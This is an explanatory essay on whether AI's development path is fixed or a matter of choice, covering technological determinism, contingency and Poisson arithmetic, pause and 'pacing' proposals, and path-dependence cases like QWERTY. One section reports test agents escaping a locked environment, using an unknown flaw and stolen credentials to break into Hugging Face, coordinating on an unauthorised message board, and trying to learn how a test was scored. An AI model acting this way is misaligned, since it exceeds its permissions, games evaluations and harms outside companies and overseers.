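# Is the Path of AI Development Open to Choice, and How Do the Policies Between Halting and Accelerating It Compare?

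## What does it mean for the path of AI to be fixed or open?

The trajectory of artificial intelligence (AI) covers which capabilities developers build, when they build them, in what kind of system, and for what uses. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, make the most capable general-purpose systems, called frontier models. Since 2023, researchers, executives and politicians have argued over whether anyone should slow that work down. Their debate rests on an older disagreement about technology in general. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) describes a strong form of technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own internal logic and dictates social change. Critics reply that this leaves out the people and institutions who decide what to fund, adopt or forbid. If the determinists are right about AI, policy can do little more than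 prepare society for its effects. Otherwise, the choice of policy matters a great deal, and the options range from a complete halt to no limits at all.

Much of the debate is confused because people call AI inevitable or a matter of choice without saying which part of its development they mean.

### Whether, when, what kind and what for

In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted a "singularity", a point at which machine intelligence would transform human life beyond recognition. Fisher and Severini (2025) note in *Making AI Inevitable* that Vinge was more certain that the singularity would happen than of how it would happen, and that he thought the technical route both unpredictable and unimportant. These views are consistent because whether something arrives and what form it takes are separate questions. Recent events show that the other parts of AI's path can also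 be fixed or open independently of one another.

AI systems already write most of the code at Anthropic, and a return to writing it by hand looks very unlikely. This does not mean AI will take over the whole job of designing its own successors. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* describes that further step as "not inevitable", and one of the futures it sketches is a stall that only a new idea could end.

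Timing can be open when almost everything else is settled. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic had built its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models and OpenAI had built GPT-5.6. Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) that Anthropic suspended both of its models for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and that OpenAI had to postpone general access to GPT-5.6 and offer it in limited tiers because officials saw abilities in it similar to those of Anthropic's models.

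The kind of AI system that researchers build depends partly on what hardware happens to be available. The computer scientist Sara Hooker coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea prevails because it suits the available chips. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) applies the term to present-day AI, where powerful hardware favoured large models, and their success attracted more demand, software and investment. With other chips, researchers might have achieved similar abilities through a different design.

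People can still choose how to use a capability after it exists. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone undetected in widely used software for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Much the same skill serves both attackers and defenders. Anthropic used the model for defence in a programme called Project Glasswing, which by Anthropic's count found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in the first weeks.

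A forecast can be confident without claiming that the path of AI is fixed. Vinge thought the transformation inevitable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Fisher and Severini place in a more modest camp, thought it likely if current trends continue and if superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) is technically feasible. Only the second condition is purely a matter of nature, since trends continue partly because people keep funding and permitting them.

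### Open to whom, and by when?

An outcome is contingent if people could have made different choices that would have changed it. This definition compares the actual world with a hypothetical one, so a claim that an outcome is contingent means little unless it is clear whose choices and what period it refers to.

MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, offer a way to put a number on it. Take some feature of the world and a decision that affects it. Let T be how long the feature lasts given the decision, and ΔT the extra time that the decision adds. Then:

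Contingency = ΔT / T

Contingency is 1 if the feature would never have existed without the decision, and 0 if the decision makes no difference to how long it lasts. In the worked example, a feature would have been present in two periods anyway, and an event makes it present in two more. Half of its four periods are due to the event, so its contingency is 1/2.

Suppose a company builds some AI capability at the start of 2027, and a rival would otherwise have built it at the start of 2028. By the end of 2028 the capability has existed for two years, one of them due to the first company, so its contingency on that company's decision is 1/2. Over fifty years, the contingency falls to 1/50. Two people could therefore call the same event a momentous choice or a foregone conclusion, without either making an arithmetic error, because they are measuring over different periods. Contingency also depends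 on whose decision we consider. If all developers and governments together could have kept the capability from ever existing, its contingency on their joint decision is 1 over any period.

MacAskill and colleagues recognise that duration is a crude measure. They sketch an alternative that measures what share of a feature's total value, rather than of its lifetime, depends on the decision. In their example, the feature grows more valuable with each period (1, 2, 4, then 8), and the event accounts for 9 of the 15 units, or 0.6. This version probably suits AI better, because a year's delay is a small part of a century but could matter for all the remaining years if people used it to make the systems safer.

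A company, a country and all countries together have different choices. A company can stop its own work at any time. Anthropic accepts this but argues that a pause by one lab would mainly change who leads, a conclusion it has an interest in as one of the labs that could pause. A government can bind every firm within its reach, as the United States did with the releases of summer 2026, but has much less power over firms abroad. The leading countries could jointly stop all frontier development if they could agree and check on one another. Checking would be hard because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos.

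Historians of technology face a version of this difficulty. *Does Technology Drive History?* summarises the historian Thomas Misa's view that sweeping claims about technology driving society tend to fail when checked closely against particular cases, while close studies of particular cases miss the large trends. Misa recommends studying mid-sized institutions, between the firm and the market or between the individual and the state. For AI, these would include regulators, standards bodies and agreements among companies, which can do things no single lab can.

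### How a frontier model is made

Such institutions could set limits at each stage of developing a model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes these stages, which run from collecting data to monitoring the finished product.

AI development depends on compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model, and on the specialised chips that supply it. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers first gather and clean an enormous amount of text, images and other material, and rules on copyright, privacy or dangerous knowledge could apply at this stage. In the next stage, pretraining, the model works through billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of its internal connections, called weights, whenever it makes mistakes. Pretraining takes weeks or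 months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. It is hard to do cheaply, so it is an obvious place for a cap on compute or a rule about who may buy chips.

Pretraining produces a base model with broad knowledge but little polish. Developers then refine it in post-training, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify, such as correct answers in mathematics. Post-training needs less compute than pretraining. But Bengio and colleagues found that recent gains in capability have increasingly come from post-training and from letting models calculate for longer when they answer, neither of which a cap on pretraining alone would cover.

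Next, developers build the model into a system by adding tools, filters and an interface, and then use it, often inside the company first. The company can give outsiders access through a website or programming interface, which it can later restrict, or publish the weights for anyone to download, which it cannot undo. Governments can require tests before release or monitoring afterwards. But rules on release don't cover internal use, which raises one of the largest worries.

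That worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the next round. *RSI Is the New AGI* traces the idea to the "intelligence explosion" that the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965. Parts of the loop now exist. Anthropic reported that by May 2026 its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. In one experiment, Claude agents (copies of the model working on their own with software tools) worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best expected results in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

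It is harder to say how much this speeds up AI development overall. The best outside estimate comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that progress was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and thought AI's contribution probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. But even the low end of the range means that forecasts which looked reasonable in 2025 now need earlier dates.

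The loop also has slow parts. Anthropic found that human review of code had become a bottleneck once Claude was producing so much of it. A company can keep this limit on its pace or remove it by taking people out of the review process, and no outsider would see that choice about timing in a product launch.

### Between a halt and unrestricted development

The strictest policy is a general halt, in which everyone stops developing more capable AI. The loosest is unrestricted development, in which companies train and release what they like, subject only to the laws that cover any business. A graded option is any policy between these two, so the term covers both a rule that only requires companies to publish a safety plan and a ban on training models above a certain size.

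*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) contrasts the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that expects catastrophe without drastic intervention, with the investor Marc Andreessen, who trusts markets to deliver progress. It finds some determinism in both views. Both also make policies between halting and accelerating AI look weak, since half-measures would fail on the first view and only get in the way of progress on the second.

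Popular labels are a poor guide to where a proposal falls between halting and accelerating AI development. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, which is close to a halt but would not restrict weaker systems. The best-known call for a "pause" also fell short of a full halt. "Pacing" means deliberately slowing gains in capability so that safety work and institutions can keep up, and Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that it does not mean halting training.

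### From the pause letter to "Pacing the Frontier"

That call came on 22 March 2023 in *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. Its signers asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. During the pause, labs and outside experts would write shared safety protocols. The signers were expressly not asking for "a pause on AI development in general". The letter drew 31,810 signatures, including those of Yoshua Bengio, Steve Wozniak and Yuval Noah Harari, but the labs went on training larger models.

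Three years later, concern had shifted from future models to the actions of existing ones. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and broken into outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nolan reported that the agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, and that they used a previously unknown software flaw and stolen credentials. Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing.

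Early reports understated the scale of the incident. Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents had traded more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and roughly 700 of them had attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how a cybersecurity test was scored, rather than to steal its answers, as first reported. All this happened before any release of the prototype, so a rule on public launches would not have applied. OpenAI afterwards deactivated and encrypted the prototype.

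A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 people have now signed, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signers say that their companies may be close to automating AI research, that society may need the option to buy time, and that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools that would let the world deliberately set the pace of automated AI development, but they do not ask anyone to slow down now.

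The signers do not all want the same thing. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote beneath the *Pacing the Frontier* text that survival requires coordinating to slow the race. People with either view can sign a request for tools, because it leaves open when anyone would use them. Anthropic had written in June that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but the statement specifies none of these.

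## Why do some people think the path is fixed?

*Pacing the Frontier* calls for tools to set the speed of AI research, which are worth building only if that speed is open to choice. Some people believe that it isn't, or won't be for long. They give three reasons, often without separating them. The first is that discoveries come in an order set by nature. The second is that rivals who adopt powerful technology gain an advantage over those who hold back. The third is that people will eventually build every important thing that can be built. Any one of these could be true without the others, and each would leave a different part of AI's path open.

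### The order of discovery

In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Robert Heilbroner (1967) argued that no society could have built the steam-mill before the hand-mill. One constraint is knowledge, since engineers must understand how steam behaves before they can use it. Another is manufacturing skill. Hero of Alexandria built a small steam engine in antiquity, but a useful one needs large, accurately cast iron cylinders, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton still had trouble fitting the piston to the cylinder in the eighteenth century. Other industries must also be able to supply the parts, which takes specialised firms and a great deal of accumulated capital.

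Heilbroner pointed out that inventors often arrive at the same thing at about the same time. He also noted that most advances are small steps from what came before. Nobody tried to get power from the atom in 1700, for example. And he thought many scientists could say roughly what technology would be capable of in twenty-five or fifty years, which would be hard if it developed at random. He thought this evidence made the idea of a fixed path worth investigating, but did not prove it.

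AI's recent history fits the pattern quite well. *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, estimates that compute per dollar has grown about 1.5 times a year for six decades. Over the last decade, better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 3 each year, mostly through many small improvements. Spending on hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year. Together, these three trends multiply "effective compute" by about 11 each year, which the report rounds down to 10. This growth depends partly on how much investors decide to spend each year, though it is steady enough to look like a law of nature. If spending stopped growing and the other two rates held, effective compute would grow about 4.5 times a year.

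Heilbroner himself allowed for choices of this kind. Manufacturers in France and then England introduced interchangeable parts, but the method didn't catch on in either country because neither government nor market showed much interest. It succeeded in the United States, where the government supported it, labour was expensive and there were no guild traditions. Heilbroner recommended what the philosopher William James called "soft determinism" about technology's influence on society. A fixed order of discovery means that a society can't have frontier models before it has advanced chips, but it doesn't determine whether or how soon a society with those chips must train frontier models.

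### How rivalry narrows the choices

Determinists need to explain why a society that could decline the next technological step takes it anyway. Military–economic adaptationism, a theory from the study of technology and society, attributes this to competition. Rulers and companies make choices, but some choices make them stronger. A country that adopts a better weapon or a more productive factory can defeat or outproduce its neighbours, who then copy it or lose their independence. Over time, the societies that remain come to use similar technology, even if nobody planned this and many people disliked it.

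The process resembles natural selection in that it acts on results, regardless of motives. A broader theory, sociotechnical selectionism, includes cases where social groups select according to their values. Military and economic rivalry is the special case in which the outcome looks most predetermined.

This argument applies only to technologies that bring power. It gives a strong reason to expect AI for weapons, hacking and industrial research, but a much weaker one to expect any particular kind of chatbot. It also applies only if rivals are free to overtake whoever holds back. If all the leading competitors kept to the same limit, none of them would fall behind by doing so, so the argument depends on whether they could keep such an agreement.

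### Whatever can be built

In *The Future of Humanity*, Nick Bostrom (2009) proposed the Technological Completion Conjecture, which holds that as long as research and development don't effectively stop, people will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". The conjecture doesn't depend on rivalry or on the route research takes. He argues that if funders neglect a capability, general progress in instruments and understanding will one day make it so easy to develop that a tiny effort is enough.

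This could happen with AI because computing costs are falling. If the compute cost of running a fixed AI workload falls by a factor of 4 each year, which Genewein and colleagues consider conservative, a job that costs $1 billion today will cost about $250,000 in six years. Training a model of a given ability gets cheaper for much the same reasons. A prohibition that only a few rich companies could break today would then have to restrain thousands of organisations.

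Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too hard to develop with any amount of effort. Or people might be able to develop it and never do so, which is what supporters of a permanent ban on superintelligence hope for. The conjecture sets no deadline, so no unbuilt technology can refute it, and it gives little guidance to a government planning for the next ten years. Bostrom adds that obtaining a capability doesn't determine whether or how people will use it. He also thinks the consequences may depend on the order in which technologies arrive and on the laws in force when they do. So someone could accept the conjecture and still think the choice of AI policy matters enormously.

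### The case for full automation

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, use versions of all three arguments. They wrote the essay for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate whole jobs rather than build tools to help workers. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, which barriers can only delay.

Much of their evidence concerns the order of discovery. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The Aztecs and the Spanish, whose civilisations had developed separately for more than 10,000 years, both had irrigation, street grids, currency, bureaucracies and standing armies. In AI, Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough compute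 to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

The Aztec comparison supports the argument from rivalry better than it supports a single order of discovery. After 10,000 years of separate development, there were large differences between the two societies as well as similarities. The Aztecs had no iron tools and did not use wheeled vehicles, and some of the differences mattered a great deal when the societies met.

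Barnett and colleagues also respond to the obvious counterexamples. They say that countries could restrict nuclear power because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectricity serve much the same purpose, but that many countries built nuclear weapons because those had no such substitute. They accept that human cloning looks like an exception, but point out that it has been feasible for only about one generation and would take many decades to give anyone a competitive advantage. They argue that efforts to prevent a technology fail when it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages.

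They think full automation meets that test. Someone with a better vacuum cleaner can still clean only one room at a time, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. The same reasoning applies to almost every job, so companies that automate completely should outcompete those that give their workers better tools, and countries that refuse AI should fall behind.

The weak point in the argument for a fixed path is the assumption that a more capable system always gives its owner an advantage. A company gains little from a system it can't control. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company deactivated the research prototype involved, even though it was more capable than the models OpenAI had released. Competition should favour the most useful systems that developers can control, and nobody knows how far those will lag behind the most capable ones.

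Barnett and colleagues also concede more about timing than their essay's title suggests. They say that delay and regulation may be possible, and that the one real choice is whether to hasten automation or wait for others to do it. But if a company can bring the date forward, the date isn't fixed, and other people may be able to push it back.

The Cosmos Institute objects that the essay uses inevitability to excuse people who speed up harmful technologies. Mechanize has a commercial interest in the conclusion, and the essay ends by inviting readers to apply for engineering jobs, but this doesn't make the argument wrong. Jan Kulveit's more damaging objection is that the essay ignores how humanity's ability to act together could change. He grants that humanity is not very coordinated at present, but argues that a civilisation able to act deliberately could choose its path through the possible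 technologies. Because water can't make agreements, the stream comparison rules this out from the start.

### How often do people make the same discovery?

Both Heilbroner and the Mechanize essay rely on simultaneous invention. *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, by the sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922), is the classic collection of cases. It lists 148 inventions that two or more people made independently at about the same time. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on any single inventor. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010) quotes one of their examples: "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" He reasons that if they are right, rerunning history would produce a very similar sequence of inventions each time.

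A list of discoveries that several people made independently can't show how common they are, because it leaves out everything that only one person found. The economist Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, gathered studies that tried to measure the rate. In structural biology, where researchers deposit almost every protein model in one database before publication, separate teams had worked on the same or closely related proteins in 2.9% of cases. The rate for patents was far lower. The US patent office issued 1,329 decisions in disputes over who had invented something first, compared with about 6.3 million successful applications, or roughly 0.02%.

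From figures like these, Clancy estimates that a researcher with a one-year project has a 2–3% chance of someone else publishing the idea first. If the researcher drops the project and that chance stays at 2–3% a year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody will have published the idea after twenty years. The counts probably miss some potential rediscoveries, because people usually stop working on a problem when they hear that someone has solved it. Even so, they suggest that for most ordinary research, nobody else is about to publish the same idea.

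Repeated discoveries can also be common without being inevitable. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton explained them with a chance model, in which many people make independent attempts and each attempt has a small probability of success. The number of people who make a given discovery then follows a Poisson distribution:

P(k) = λᵏe^(−λ) / k!

Here λ is the expected number of discoverers and P(k) is the probability that there are exactly k of them. If λ is 1, there is a 37% chance that nobody makes the discovery, a 37% chance that one person does, and a 26% chance that two or more do. A historian of such a world could compile a long list of simultaneous inventions even though people had missed more than a third of the possible discoveries.

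Li, Lin and Wu (2025) found in *Is Science Inevitable?* that breakthroughs typically come as multiple discoveries, which seems to set them apart from ordinary papers. They searched more than 40 million journal articles for papers that had independently displaced the same older reference, so that later authors cited the new work instead. Some breakthroughs had many more discoverers than a simple Poisson model predicts. Two papers can displace the same reference without containing the same idea, so the result suggests that if one discoverer hadn't replaced the older work, somebody else would have, perhaps by another method.

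Clancy concludes that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big. AI is probably one of these ideas, since every leading developer knows how valuable automated AI research would be. So it is reasonable to expect several teams to develop any major capability within reach, though there is less reason to expect them to build the same kind of system.

### What changes when one team holds back

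The Poisson formula can also be used to estimate how much one company's restraint would achieve. Suppose four equally capable teams are working towards an AI result, and each is expected to reach it once in five years. Then λ is 4 over five years. If one team withdraws, λ falls to 3, and the chance that none of the other three succeeds in that time is e⁻³, or about 5%. If a shared constraint, such as a limit on compute, then halved the pace of those three, λ would fall to 1.5 and the chance that none succeeds would rise to about 22%.

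| Situation | Expected successes in five years (λ) | Chance that nobody succeeds in five years | Expected wait for the first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four teams at full speed | 4 | 2% | 15 months |
| One withdraws, three at full speed | 3 | 5% | 20 months |
| Four teams at half speed | 2 | 14% | 30 months |
| One withdraws, three at half speed | 1.5 | 22% | 40 months |

The expected wait grows by five months if one of the four teams withdraws, and by fifteen if all four keep working at half speed. This is the arithmetic behind Anthropic's argument that a pause by one lab would mainly change who leads. But the result depends on the teams being roughly equal. If one company accounted for half of the total pace, its withdrawal alone would double the wait.

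The common constraint mostly delays the result. Over twenty years, three teams working at half speed would average six successes between them, and the chance that none had succeeded would be about 1 in 400. To prevent the result permanently, a constraint would have to keep every team's rate close to zero indefinitely.

All these figures assume that the teams succeed or fail independently, but real teams use similar chips and methods, so the same obstacle could stop all of them. Suppose there is a 50% chance that current methods can't produce the result at all, and that if they can, the expected number of successes is six. The average is still three, but the chance that nobody succeeds is now just over 50% instead of 5%. A mix of easy and impossible problems could also produce a long tail like the one Li and colleagues found.

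Teams also learn from one another. If the others rely on the leader's published research, the leader's withdrawal will slow them too, and restraint by one company will achieve more than the table suggests. It will achieve less if they hire the leader's researchers and take over its customers. The rates will also change as compute gets cheaper, because more teams will be able to afford to reach the result each year.

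### Large scales and small ones

Determinists and their critics can both be right if they are describing different scales. Determinism fits whole civilisations over centuries better than it fits companies over a few years. Competition acts slowly, so a company or country can often survive a bad choice for years. Over longer periods and across larger groups, individual decisions and accidents tend to cancel out. Bostrom makes a similar point about a traveller who may be hard to locate an hour after setting out but will predictably have arrived after five hours.

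Science in wartime shows how much can vary over shorter periods. During the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations that went to the other side's papers fell by 85%. In a study that Clancy describes, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger compared the titles of papers from the two sides and found that their subjects grew less alike each year until the war ended. The separation lasted much longer in the Cold War. Soviet mathematicians developed whole fields that Americans had barely worked on, and the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis found that they had worked extensively on a kind of problem that had stumped him for twenty years. But both superpowers built large nuclear arsenals, as military–economic adaptationism would predict.

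AI policy deals with a few companies and governments over years or decades, and choices at that scale have often made a lasting difference. But AI also affects military and economic strength more directly than most mathematics does. If AI research keeps accelerating, a year's delay will set a country further back than it once did, and competition may narrow its choices within years rather than generations.

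Heilbroner thought that the strength of determinism depended on institutions too. He saw it as a problem of an age that had released the forces of technical change while its means of guiding them were "still rudimentary". He expected the problem to last until the public had far more control over technology than it did in 1967.

### When belief in inevitability makes itself true

People who think control is impossible are unlikely to build the institutions that control requires. Rachel Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looked for this effect in 15 hours of testimony from six US Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024. She grouped statements by theme and found that technology executives often presented AI's development as unstoppable. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia told senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". Senator Cory Booker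 had used the same image at an earlier hearing. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush with few law enforcers.

Leach argues that belief in inevitability led Blumenthal to dismiss the idea of slowing AI down. She may be right, but his words could also simply mean that he doubted a pause was politically possible. His complaint about a shortage of law enforcers also seems inconsistent with arguing against law. Leach's method can identify which ideas recur in the hearings, but not whether the testimony changed any senator's mind. Of the senators she quotes, only Blumenthal rejects a pause outright.

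Leach also notices a tension in the industry's case, since its representatives called AI inevitable yet warned that heavy regulation could hold it back. These claims are consistent if they meant that somebody will build AI and that regulation would determine who does. Dally, for instance, wanted to preserve the American lead. On that reading, though, inevitability is no argument against rules that apply to every leading country, because such rules need not give the lead to anyone.

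Taylor Dotson (2015), who studies technology and society, suggests that such beliefs also come from ordinary life, because the constraints people live under shape what they can imagine changing. Whether such a belief is self-fulfilling depends on what people would do without it. Suppose two governments would each limit the training of AI models if they expected the other to do the same, and would otherwise build as fast as they could. Both will hold back if they expect restraint, but if they expect a race, they will race and each will take the other's behaviour as proof that it was right. Confident talk of an inevitable race could therefore move them from restraint to racing. It would make no difference if each government preferred to build regardless of what the other did.

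Similarly, investors who expect rapid progress pay for more chips and researchers, which helps produce that progress. Predictions can also defeat themselves. A warning that dangerous systems will soon arrive may persuade people to prevent them, as the 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" was meant to do. But a belief cannot make a physically impossible system work or keep an already released program from running.

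## How can early choices decide which technology wins?

Even if somebody was bound to build powerful AI, it did not have to take the form of large language models, which learn by predicting text. Economists who study path dependence, the way early events shape later outcomes, offer one explanation of how a particular design prevails. When a technology improves as more people adopt it, a small early lead can grow until nobody has a reason to choose anything else, even if another technology would have served people better.

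### A contest between two technologies

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, gave this idea its standard form. Suppose two new technologies, A and B, do the same job, and people arrive one at a time, choose one and keep it. Half of them value A at 10 and B at 6, and the other half value A at 6 and B at 10. Each adoption of a technology adds 1 to its value for later arrivals, perhaps because its makers have learned to build it better.

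Each new person is equally likely to favour A or B, and nobody knows which kind will arrive next. At first everyone chooses their own favourite. But once A leads by more than 4 users, it is worth more even to people who favour B, so everyone chooses A from then on and its lead keeps growing.

| Adoptions so far | Values for someone who prefers A | Values for someone who prefers B | Chance that A takes over |
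|---|---|---|---|
| A 0, B 0 | A 10, B 6 | A 6, B 10 | 50% |
| A 1, B 0 | A 11, B 6 | A 7, B 10 | 60% |
| A 6, B 3 | A 16, B 9 | A 12, B 13 | 80% |
| A 8, B 3 | A 18, B 9 | A 14, B 13 | 100% |

Neither technology is better overall, so the order in which adopters arrive is all that decides the winner. The first adopter raises technology A's chance of winning from 50% to 60% or lowers it to 40%. On average, one technology has won after 25 adoptions.

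The lead needed is the strength of people's preference divided by the gain from each adoption, here (10 − 6) / 1 = 4. If each adoption added only 0.1, the winner would need a lead of more than 40, and the contest would last about 1,700 adoptions on average. If adoption added nothing, each technology would keep about half the market. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), which presents an earlier version of the model, also covers technologies that get worse or more expensive with use, such as hydroelectric power once the best dam sites are taken. Early accidents have no lasting effect on market shares in those cases either.

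The model also shows why the timing of policy matters. Suppose even people who prefer B start choosing A once A has 15 adopters and B has 10. Each of them now gets 21 from A and 20 from B, so a subsidy for B of slightly more than 1 would make them choose B again. After another hundred adoptions of A, the subsidy would have to exceed 101.

### The typewriter keyboard

The best-known test of the theory is the QWERTY keyboard. According to *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985), the printer Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of an early typewriter to stop its typebars, the metal arms that carry the letters, from jamming. The arms maker Remington acquired the manufacturing rights in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rivals without typebars soon appeared. Some used the "Ideal" keyboard, whose main row held ten letters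 that can spell over 70% of English words.

David thinks that touch typing decided the contest between keyboard layouts. Touch typists had used Remington's QWERTY layout since the method began in the late 1880s. Offices bought machines that trained typists could use, which gave new typists a reason to learn the same layout. Typists could not easily relearn, but manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, so between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY.

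David also called QWERTY the "wrong system", but this claim has held up less well. He relied on US Navy experiments from the 1940s, in which typists who switched to August Dvorak's rival layout sped up so much that the retraining paid for itself within ten days. *The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) attacked this evidence, and *The Dvorak Keyboard* describes the Navy study as biased at best and possibly fabricated. The ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis preferred put Dvorak's advantage at 2% to 6%, too little to justify retraining people who already type.

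Yet a small advantage should attract people who are just learning to type. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, argues that in ordinary competition an advantage of even a few per cent would help a product displace its rival, unless something stood in the way. Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, adds that Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's point about who was teaching touch typing and which layout they taught.

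Kay's *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* (2013) suggests that QWERTY was meant to let typists work faster by preventing jams. Newspapers have often repeated that it was meant to slow them down, as Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) documents. Typebars were most likely to jam when two neighbours rose in quick succession. Kay counted how often this would have happened to someone typing *A Tale of Two Cities* on an 1896 Remington. It would have happened 158 times with QWERTY, or about once every 860 words, compared with 9,649 times with an alphabetical layout and 5,099 with Dvorak's. QWERTY was therefore excellent at preventing jams, but later machines did not have that problem. Its early success may have owed little to luck, but David's account is still the best explanation of why it outlived the typebars.

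### The nuclear reactor

The same thing may have happened with nuclear reactors, a far more expensive technology. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, traces the dominance of light-water reactors to the US Navy's choice of them for submarines. These reactors use ordinary water to cool the core and slow down neutrons. They suited submarines because they could be very compact and because naval engineers already understood water systems, according to What is Nuclear's *Nuclear Reactor Development History*. Compactness matters much less on land, but Admiral Hyman Rickover's team adapted a naval design for the first US nuclear power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, and had it running within four years of breaking ground, according to Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?*

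Nobody knew then which design would be cheapest. Cowan cites a 1954 summary of cost studies that estimated electricity would cost 6.4 mills (thousandths of a dollar) per kilowatt-hour from one light-water design, 6.5 from a fast breeder reactor, and 10.3 from a sodium-graphite reactor. According to the summary, even the gap between 6.4 and 10.3 might fall within the margin of uncertainty. Builders then gained most of their experience with light-water reactors. By one estimate, completing a first plant cut the cost of later ones by 12%, and completing a second cut it by another 4%.

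Expectations had the same effect. In 1963 General Electric promised electricity from its Oyster Creek plant at 60% below the cost that the US Atomic Energy Commission had quoted a year earlier. By 1968 the average reactor on order had a capacity of 926 megawatts, although the largest light-water reactor that had run for a year had a capacity of only 200. Buyers ordered these reactors expecting improvements that other buyers would help pay for.

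It is harder to show that light water was the worse technology. Heavy-water reactors had performed better by 1987, but Cowan's comparison does not adjust for differences in regulation, and the gap shrinks if each country counts equally. The other designs also never received as much development. And the Navy's decision was hardly a chance event of the kind in Arthur's model, since a government paid for light water for a military purpose.

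### Could anyone have done better?

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence, which amount to harmless, regrettable and avoidable lock-in. Lock-in is harmless if the outcome is as good as any alternative, as when a country settles on driving on the left. It is regrettable if people later discover that another choice would have been better, but could not have known this at the time. It is avoidable if people could feasibly have recognised and reached a better outcome but did not. Liebowitz and Margolis think that only avoidable lock-in is a market failure, and that it is rare.

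They build their case on another of Arthur's examples, in which everyone has the same preferences. Technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 1 with every ten adoptions. Technology B is worth only 4 at first but gains 3 with every ten. Each newcomer compares what the two are worth at the time and chooses A. After ninety adoptions A is worth 19, whereas B would have been worth 31 after the same number. The adopters' short-sightedness causes the bad outcome here, and the order in which they arrive makes no difference.

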